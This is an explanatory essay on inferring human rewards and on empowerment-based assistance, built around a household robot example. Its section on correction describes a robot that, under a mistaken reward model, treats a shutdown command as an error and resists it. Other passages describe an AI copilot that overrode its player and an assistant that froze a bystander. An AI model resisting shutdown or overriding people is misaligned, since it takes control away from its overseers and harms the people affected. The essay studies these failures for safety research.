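Random errors shrink as the robot collects more data, but errors from a wrong model of Walter do not. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate a model of a person has to be, and found both a worrying answer and a hopeful one.

A robot's model of people can be almost entirely accurate and still lead it to a very large error about what someone wants. Suppose people who hate warm rooms have a habit of setting the thermostat to exactly 21.37°C. A robot that doesn't know this sees Walter choose 21.37°C and infers that he likes warmth. Its model of people is otherwise accurate, since the habit affects only a very narrow range of settings. Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions can vary continuously, one can always invent a quirk like this to fit the observed data. They consider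 it unlikely in practice, because the quirk would have to occur at exactly the actions the robot saw.

The hopeful answer requires two assumptions. Only one reward function may fit the data best, and behaviour has to respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Then

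average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × (average error in the model of behaviour)

where c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where a demonstrator could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a larger one. Some demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. In all the tests, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model came closer to the demonstrator's real behaviour.

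A rough model of a person's choices may also be good enough if it includes the right type of bias. In *Human irrationality*, inference was much worse when the observer assumed ordinary noisy choices but the simulated person had some other bias. Knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the observer was wrong about its strength.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward numbers, which may be a poor guide to what a helper should do. Changing the reward for chips from +0.001 to −0.001 barely changes the number, but it turns a reason to serve them into a reason not to. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank policies.

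On this measure, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can allow a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose Walter can spend an evening cooking for the freezer, which lowers his reward by 100 that night and raises it the next day. He is equally likely to cook or not, so the discounted benefit must equal 100. If his discount factor is 0.9, the benefit is 100 ÷ 0.9 = 111.1. If the robot thinks his discount factor is 0.91, it infers a benefit of 109.9. A shop then offers the same meals at a price worth 110.5, to be paid on the day he eats them. Walter would gain 0.6 by buying them, but the robot expects him to lose 0.6 and turns the offer down.

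The robot went wrong because a large cost and a large benefit almost cancelled out. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards of this kind exist for any error in the discount factor, however small, and that an error about how the environment works causes the same problem. They also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee accurate inference from slightly inaccurate records of behaviour. For example, someone who barely prefers chips to soup behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers soup, so a small error in the records can make one look like the other.

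These are worst cases. In the last one, if Walter barely cares, he loses little when the robot gets his preference backwards. But the sympathy framework rescales the recipient's rewards to match the helper's, so it could turn a weak preference that the robot inferred backwards into a strong one.

The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume away most of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate study. Each test in Hong's paper had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A household robot would have to infer many rewards and use them in situations it had never seen, so the hopeful result gives little assurance about such a robot. The result does give researchers a reason to improve their models of people.

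### When the inferred reward leaves something out

A helper may estimate every reward on its list correctly and still miss something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem using the example of a company's recommendation system, which affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. All four matter equally, but well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement. The paper represents limited attention by requiring the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100.

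Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Halfway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the true total rises too, because the gains in revenue and engagement outweigh the losses in diversity and well-being. After the halfway point, the score keeps rising while the true total falls. In this table, diversity and well-being can't drop below zero. If they could, the loss could be much greater.

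Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, this happens whichever attributes the designers leave out and however the system optimises. Every attribute on the list must be worth having, and resources must be limited, so that ever-larger gains in one attribute require ever-larger losses in another. Such trades must eventually stop being worthwhile, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A robot that served Walter's taste in food but had no measure of his friendships could meet these conditions if it kept finding ways to improve dinner at the expense of his evenings out.

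An inferred reward can also mistake a means for an end, as the sympathetic helper's did when it gave opening a door a reward of +10.8. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can do a lot of damage. An agent can reach a goal worth M, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it gets another chance. If the wait is 1,000 steps, reaching the goal earns about M ÷ 1,000 per step. If the inferred reward also gives M ÷ 20 for each step spent at a stage on the way, the agent earns 50 times as much by stopping there and never reaching the goal.

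### When help changes the evidence

These errors could affect any system that learns a reward, but a helper also changes the behaviour it learns from. Suppose Walter would cook on half of all evenings without help. The robot can't predict which ones, so it makes dinner on a random half. Walter now cooks on half of the remaining evenings, or a quarter of the total. If the robot concludes that he wants to cook only a quarter of the time and takes over the other three quarters, he will cook on an eighth. The robot could then take this further drop as evidence that he wants even more help.

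The robot could avoid this by counting only the evenings when Walter had the choice. But if he gets out of practice, he may cook less on those evenings too, and the robot will have trouble telling whether he has lost interest or confidence. The robot may also have changed his reward function, in which case it's unclear whose standards to use.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which an observer only watches and infers rewards from someone who is still learning which option gives the highest reward. When the observer was wrong about the learner's initial beliefs, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank as it saw more. This is encouraging for a robot watching Walter get used to a new cooker. It is weaker evidence about a robot and a person who keep adapting to each other, because they may never stop changing.

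### One assumption in many homes

If a company sells 10,000 helpers built on the same assumptions, they all share any errors in those assumptions. Suppose each helper misjudges how much good it is doing by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Some guess too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel, and the total is typically off by about √10,000 = 100. If the helpers also share an error of 0.1, the shared errors don't cancel, and they shift the total by 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

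Helpers are likely to share errors because designers choose from so few models. Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods use one of three simple models of behaviour, all of which treat people as more or less rational. If the helpers all assume that people eat what they like best, they will all conclude that tired people love toast, and comparing their conclusions will seem to confirm the mistake rather than reveal it.

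A wrongly inferred reward also does more harm when a helper tries harder to serve it. In the kitchen experiment, for example, "kinder" settings sometimes left the chef worse off. A company that responded to complaints by making its helpers more devoted could therefore increase the harm in every home that uses them.

### Keeping uncertainty and asking questions

The usual remedy for the optimizer's curse is to discount high estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends Smith and Winkler's method, which starts with a reasonable guess about how much the options differ and uses Bayes' rule to adjust each estimate. If the true values of dinners vary as much as the robot's errors do, the robot should halve any apparent advantage, so a dinner that looks 3 better than average is probably about 1.5 better. The adjustment works only if the robot knows how large its errors tend to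 be, and it can't correct for a bias that the robot doesn't suspect.

A robot that can identify what it is unsure about can ask for more information. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot detects which features vary more than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It then tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

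The researchers tested three kinds of request on 12 people with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the result by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far and left people to spot the problem. Naming the feature worked better partly because the robot knew what people were attending to and could give the right demonstrations more weight.

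The gain was small, and the test was easier than real life. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, and they told participants beforehand what mattered. The robot could also ask only about features on its list, which included the laptop.

An observer can also choose where to watch. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first watches an expert in each available environment. It then picks whichever environment would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter in other environments. The method learned equally useful rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed.

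The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert behaves as the model predicts. If the expert doesn't, the method can still give a guarantee, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. More demonstrations don't remove that error, so asking better questions mainly helps with missing data, not with a wrong model of the person.

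### Acting cautiously

A helper can also reduce the harm from its remaining errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* studies *pessimistic* selection, which lowers an option's score when the system is unsure of it. Suppose the robot rates Walter's usual dinner at 4, give or take 0.2, and a new dish at 5, give or take 2. If it subtracts the uncertainty, the scores are 3.8 and 3, so it serves the usual dinner. A robot that always did this might never find out that he loves the new dish. Subtracting uncertainty also wouldn't protect him from options the robot was confidently wrong about.

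An agent may learn the wrong goal because the right and wrong goals nearly always lead to the same behavior during training. If they differ on one evening in a thousand, an agent that fails on that evening still has an excellent average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward allows this failure, while training to keep the largest regret in any situation small prevents it. But calculating regret requires the correct reward, and a helper has only an estimate.

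Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider having the robot keep everything outside its list unchanged, so that any gain on the list is a real gain. But the robot would need to know what those other things are, and the problem arose because nobody could list them.

In the same model, people can also update the list. If the robot wastes nothing and people regularly tell it to work on whatever matters most to them at the moment, each small step makes them better off, provided the updates come faster than the robot can do damage. If the robot may waste things, for example by destroying a lot of something unlisted for a tiny gain in something listed, the only safe plan is to turn it off at once. Combining updates with a robot that leaves everything unlisted unchanged leads to the best possible outcome, but the model assumes that people always know what matters to them.

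### Accepting correction

A person can turn a robot off only if the robot allows it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) counts the *off-switch game* among the attempts to design agents that place the same value on being shut down as people do, or are at least indifferent to it. In the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot has a plan but doesn't know how good the plan is for the person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

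Suppose Walter's robot is considering whether to cancel his vegetable delivery. It estimates a 60 percent chance that cancelling is worth +5 to him and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −5. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets Walter decide, and he switches it off exactly when the plan is bad, the average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3. The robot should therefore let him decide, because his decision shows whether the plan is good, which the robot doesn't know.

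This reason for waiting is weaker if Walter makes mistakes. If he gives the wrong answer 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 5 = 1, which is no better than going ahead. If he is wrong more often, the robot expects to do better by ignoring him. As with orders in general, the outcome depends on whether the robot's model of him is right.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which that dependence defeats the purpose of the switch, because a programmer's mistake about the possible rewards can remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that cancelling the delivery is worth +5 or that it is worth +2, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. Cancelling immediately then has an expected value of 3.8. Waiting is worth at most the same, and only 3.6 if the robot thinks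 Walter presses the switch by mistake 5 percent of the time. When Walter does press the switch, the robot can only interpret this as one of those mistakes.

The robot thus resists correction when its list of possible rewards is wrong, which is when Walter most needs to correct it. Carey argues that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked component works properly. That component would not need any information about vegetables. Walter would still have to notice that the delivery had stopped, and after three weeks of eating toast he might have no reason to check.

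## Can an agent help without inferring rewards?

An agent can help someone without inferring their rewards by giving them more options. Walter's robot watched him eat toast for three weeks and drew the wrong conclusion about his tastes. If it had mended his oven instead, he could have cooked a hot dinner or kept eating toast, and the robot wouldn't have needed to know which he preferred.

Some researchers build helpers that increase what the recipient is able to do and leave the choice of ends to the recipient. This avoids much of the difficulty of identifying rewards. However long a helper watches Walter, it cannot tell whether he is ordinary or anti-rational, always choosing what he likes least. But it can see that a locked door keeps him out of the kitchen in either case.

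### Counting what someone can do

The simplest measure is the number of states a person can reach. Suppose Walter can reach 2 rooms while a door is locked and 8 if it is opened. Researchers usually take the base-2 logarithm of this number and express the result in *bits*. Two rooms are 1 bit and eight rooms are 3 bits, so opening the door adds 2 bits, whichever room he wants.

Empowerment also takes into account how far the person's own actions determine the result. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), use a definition that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005:

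empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of (uncertainty about the final state − uncertainty that remains once we know the actions)

The difference in brackets is the *mutual information* between actions and results. If Walter can walk to any of the eight rooms, the difference is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If he instead has to take a faulty lift that stops at a random room, he can still end up in any of them, but the button he presses doesn't affect which one, so his empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

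### Clearing a path

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The goal-inference helper kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities as the person moved. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

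| Helper | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals, right one included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two possible goals, right one missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference was faster when it worked. When it failed, the helper had put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and neither moved again.

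The researchers also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. People landed 33 percent of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for empowerment, and 17 percent when it didn't. The bonus taught the copilot to slow and steady the craft. Training also rewarded both copilots for successful landings, so the result supports adding empowerment to an ordinary reward but doesn't show that empowerment can replace that reward. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and nobody could land.

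### Three estimates of choice

AvE has to simulate what would happen if the person acted differently, which requires a simulator of their world. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They proposed three estimates of how much choice a recipient has:

- *Discrete choice* counts the states the recipient can reach within a set number of steps.
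- *Entropic choice* measures how uncertain the recipient's future state is, so unlikely states count for less.
- *Immediate choice* looks one step ahead and measures how uncertain the recipient's next action is.

Suppose Walter can reach eight rooms but goes to the kitchen 93 percent of the time and to each of the others 1 percent of the time. His discrete choice is 8 rooms, or 3 bits, but his entropic choice is only about 0.6 bits. Someone who knows what he wants therefore seems to have little choice, and a helper could raise his score by making him less decisive. The faulty lift would also score the full 3 bits, because entropic choice doesn't subtract randomness that Walter can't control.

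Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these estimates on recipients with fixed policies. In one small grid, the recipient could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the helper only had to stay out of the way. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future (a high discount factor) held the door open and left the corridor clear. A short-sighted helper left the door shut. One with a high discount factor but a short look-ahead blocked the corridor entrance, because the recipient would have few options in a dead end.

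AvE's success also depended on how far it looked ahead. Of the settings from 1 to 12 steps, it opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2, so only the 2-step setting worked in both grids. A helper trained on the recipient's actual reward always succeeded.

In three harder tests, however, helpers that maximised choice did about as well as helpers trained on the actual reward, or better:

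- **Foraging.** Two agents could eat an apple only by standing on different sides of it at once. The choice-maximising helper ended up about as useful as one that shared the recipient's reward.
- **Tag.** Three helpers protected a recipient from pursuers. The pursuers caught it less often when the helpers maximised its choice than when they shared its reward. The researchers suggest that the recipient's choice changes at every step, whereas its reward gave the helpers little to learn from until somebody caught it.
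- **Sharing resources.** A helper divided three kinds of goods between two consumers, each of whom disliked one kind. The consumers failed to get what they tried to consume 7 to 8 percent of the time, about the same as with a helper trained on their rewards (8 percent). With random sharing, they failed 34 percent of the time.

In foraging and tag, the researchers calculated immediate choice directly from the recipient's policy, which the recipient had learned by training on its own reward. A real helper would have to estimate that policy. A forager waiting for a partner beside one apple has one sensible action, and a forager with a willing partner has several, so the uncertainty of its next move partly reflects what it finds worth doing. The helpers never saw a reward, but the measure they maximised contained some information about it.

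### Following the cook's lead

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to larger worlds. It defines *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between what a person actually does now and the states that follow. Neural networks estimate this by comparing how likely a future state is with and without knowledge of the person's action. If Walter turns left and this makes him four times as likely to end up in the kitchen, that outcome contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

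They also prove a link between empowerment and reward. For a Boltzmann-rational person and a helper that looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

where β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions and e is about 2.718. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. But the average covers every reward function the person might have, with those functions spread evenly over all the states of the world. Walter has only one reward function, and it is mostly about dinner. A helper could do well on this average and be no use to him.

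In three Overcooked kitchens, the helper worked with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The pairs scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 60, 6.0 and 39 when the helper inferred the cook's reward, and 37, 5.7 and 5 with AvE. Reward inference was a weak baseline, because a helper that moved at random scored 59, 6.0 and 69, about the same in the first two kitchens and much better in the third.

The new helper tended to follow the cook's lead. In one kitchen, it waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. The helper's objective rewarded this because it made the cook's decision matter more, but filling the other pot might have produced soup sooner.

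### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

A coding assistant often suggests a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write only the predictable part and leave the next decision to the programmer.

The method, called Empower, needs only existing programs as training data. It picks a point in a program and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text that follows. It multiplies these probabilities and stops before the product falls below a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces. It leaves out the fourth, where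 the program could continue in several ways.

With a simulated programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent over assistants trained simply to continue the text. The researchers then had 18 people try an Empower assistant and an untrained one that could write at most 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) at a time:

| Measure | Empower | Untrained assistant |
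|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's advantage was wasting less of their time. All the tasks were competition-style programming problems, where writing the obvious next line is usually a chore. In other settings, people may want to do predictable things themselves. For example, an assistant could easily predict most of Walter's birthday message to Ruth, but he might still want to write it himself.

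### Is empowering people nearly enough?

A much bolder argument is that an AI that empowered humanity would need little else to be safe. It relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals need many of the same things along the way. Whether Walter wants to paint, travel or study, it helps him to be healthy, well informed and financially secure. The further ahead he plans, the more his early steps resemble everyone else's. On this view, an AI could take those steps for us without a detailed model of our values. It would also avoid locking in today's values, which could be disastrous if they would otherwise change over the coming centuries. And since a selfish AI would already need to estimate its own empowerment, engineers might only have to redirect that calculation towards people.

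Maximising a person's empowerment avoids the ambiguity of inferred rewards, but it depends on influence being a good substitute for getting what one wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the two can diverge completely. Suppose Walter's robot can install one of two control panels. The first lets him choose among 4 dinners (2 bits), and the second among 1,024 patterns on a screen he never looks at (10 bits). A robot that maximises his empowerment will install the second panel.

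Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the buttons do what Walter expects. If the robot rewired the dinner panel so that no button brought the dish on its label, the panel would still give him 2 bits of empowerment. He could learn a fixed rewiring, but if a machine encrypted everything he did and used the result to decide the fate of the world, he would have enormous influence and no way to steer it.

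Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by the goals a person could attain. Leaving aside delays, their formula is

power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal if the person pursued it)²

Four dinners that Walter can be sure of getting are worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt works only half the time, they are worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. If he trusts the labels on the rewired panel, its dinners add nothing. The screen adds nothing either, unless the designer lists its patterns as separate goals.

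This repair brings back some of the work that empowerment was supposed to avoid. The robot doesn't have to know Walter's goal, but somebody has to supply a list of possible goals and a model of how he would pursue each one. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) cautiously suggest that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective on its own.

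### Unwanted options and final choices

People want health and money for the sake of other things, and getting those things usually means giving up options. Suppose Walter is choosing among eight flats. Until he signs a lease, he has 3 bits of choice about where to live, and afterwards he has none. A robot that maximized only his empowerment would keep stopping him from signing. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason.

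The helper that blocked the corridor and the copilot that wouldn't land made small versions of this mistake. Looking further ahead stopped the helper from blocking the corridor, because the recipient could come back out. This may not work when a choice is permanent, because the helper would also count more years without the lost options.

Extra options can also harm those who use them badly. Without the barrier, the rats that climbed over it to reach an electrified rod would have had more freedom and got more shocks. Some options are also a nuisance. After a long day, Walter may be glad if somebody else picks dinner.

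People's approval is an unreliable guide to when handing decisions to a helper is good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. An assistant trained on those ratings could learn to take over people's decisions, which is a good reason to track empowerment separately. But neither a high rating nor a count of someone's options shows whether they sensibly delegated a chore or stopped thinking for themselves.

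### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that gives one person more options may leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 layouts of a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. One assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and acted on it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

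| What the assistant could do | Maximised user's empowerment | Inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. So neither approach protected bystanders, and goal inference was much worse for them once the assistant had more power. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for such movements. If that is right, the better result came from a detail of the calculation rather than from concern for the bystander.

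Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner where the user never needed to go, and the assistant left the box there. Leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment in these figures because an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, the new version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. The researchers weighted the two people equally, and anyone who wants different weights faces the same problem as when weighing several people's rewards.

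### When to infer and when to open doors

How much a helper should rely on inference depends partly on how good its guess is. Suppose Walter comes home with his arms full. The robot can run ahead and prepare one room, which is worth 4 to him if it picks the right one and 0 otherwise, or it can clear the hallway, which is worth 3 wherever he is going. It should guess only if it is more than 75 percent sure. If he is carrying shopping, the robot is probably that sure. If he could equally well be heading for any of eight rooms, guessing is worth only 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 on average.

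This fits the results in the grid with the heavy blocks, where goal inference did better when the list of goals was short and correct, but failed badly when the list was long or wrong. Inference should also do better when someone is making a final choice, or can't use more options without further help. For example, offering more kinds of food does little for someone who can't feed himself. Empowerment should do better when the helper hardly knows the person, when its model of them is poor, or when acting on a wrong guess would block what the person wants.

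A helper can also combine goal inference with empowerment. Du and colleagues point out that their goal-inferring helper could have escaped its worst failure by switching to empowerment, since moving the block would have given the person beside the blocked square more options. Walter's robot could mend the oven before it knows what he likes to eat. Once he puts a stew in the oven, the robot has evidence of what he wants and should stop offering him alternatives.
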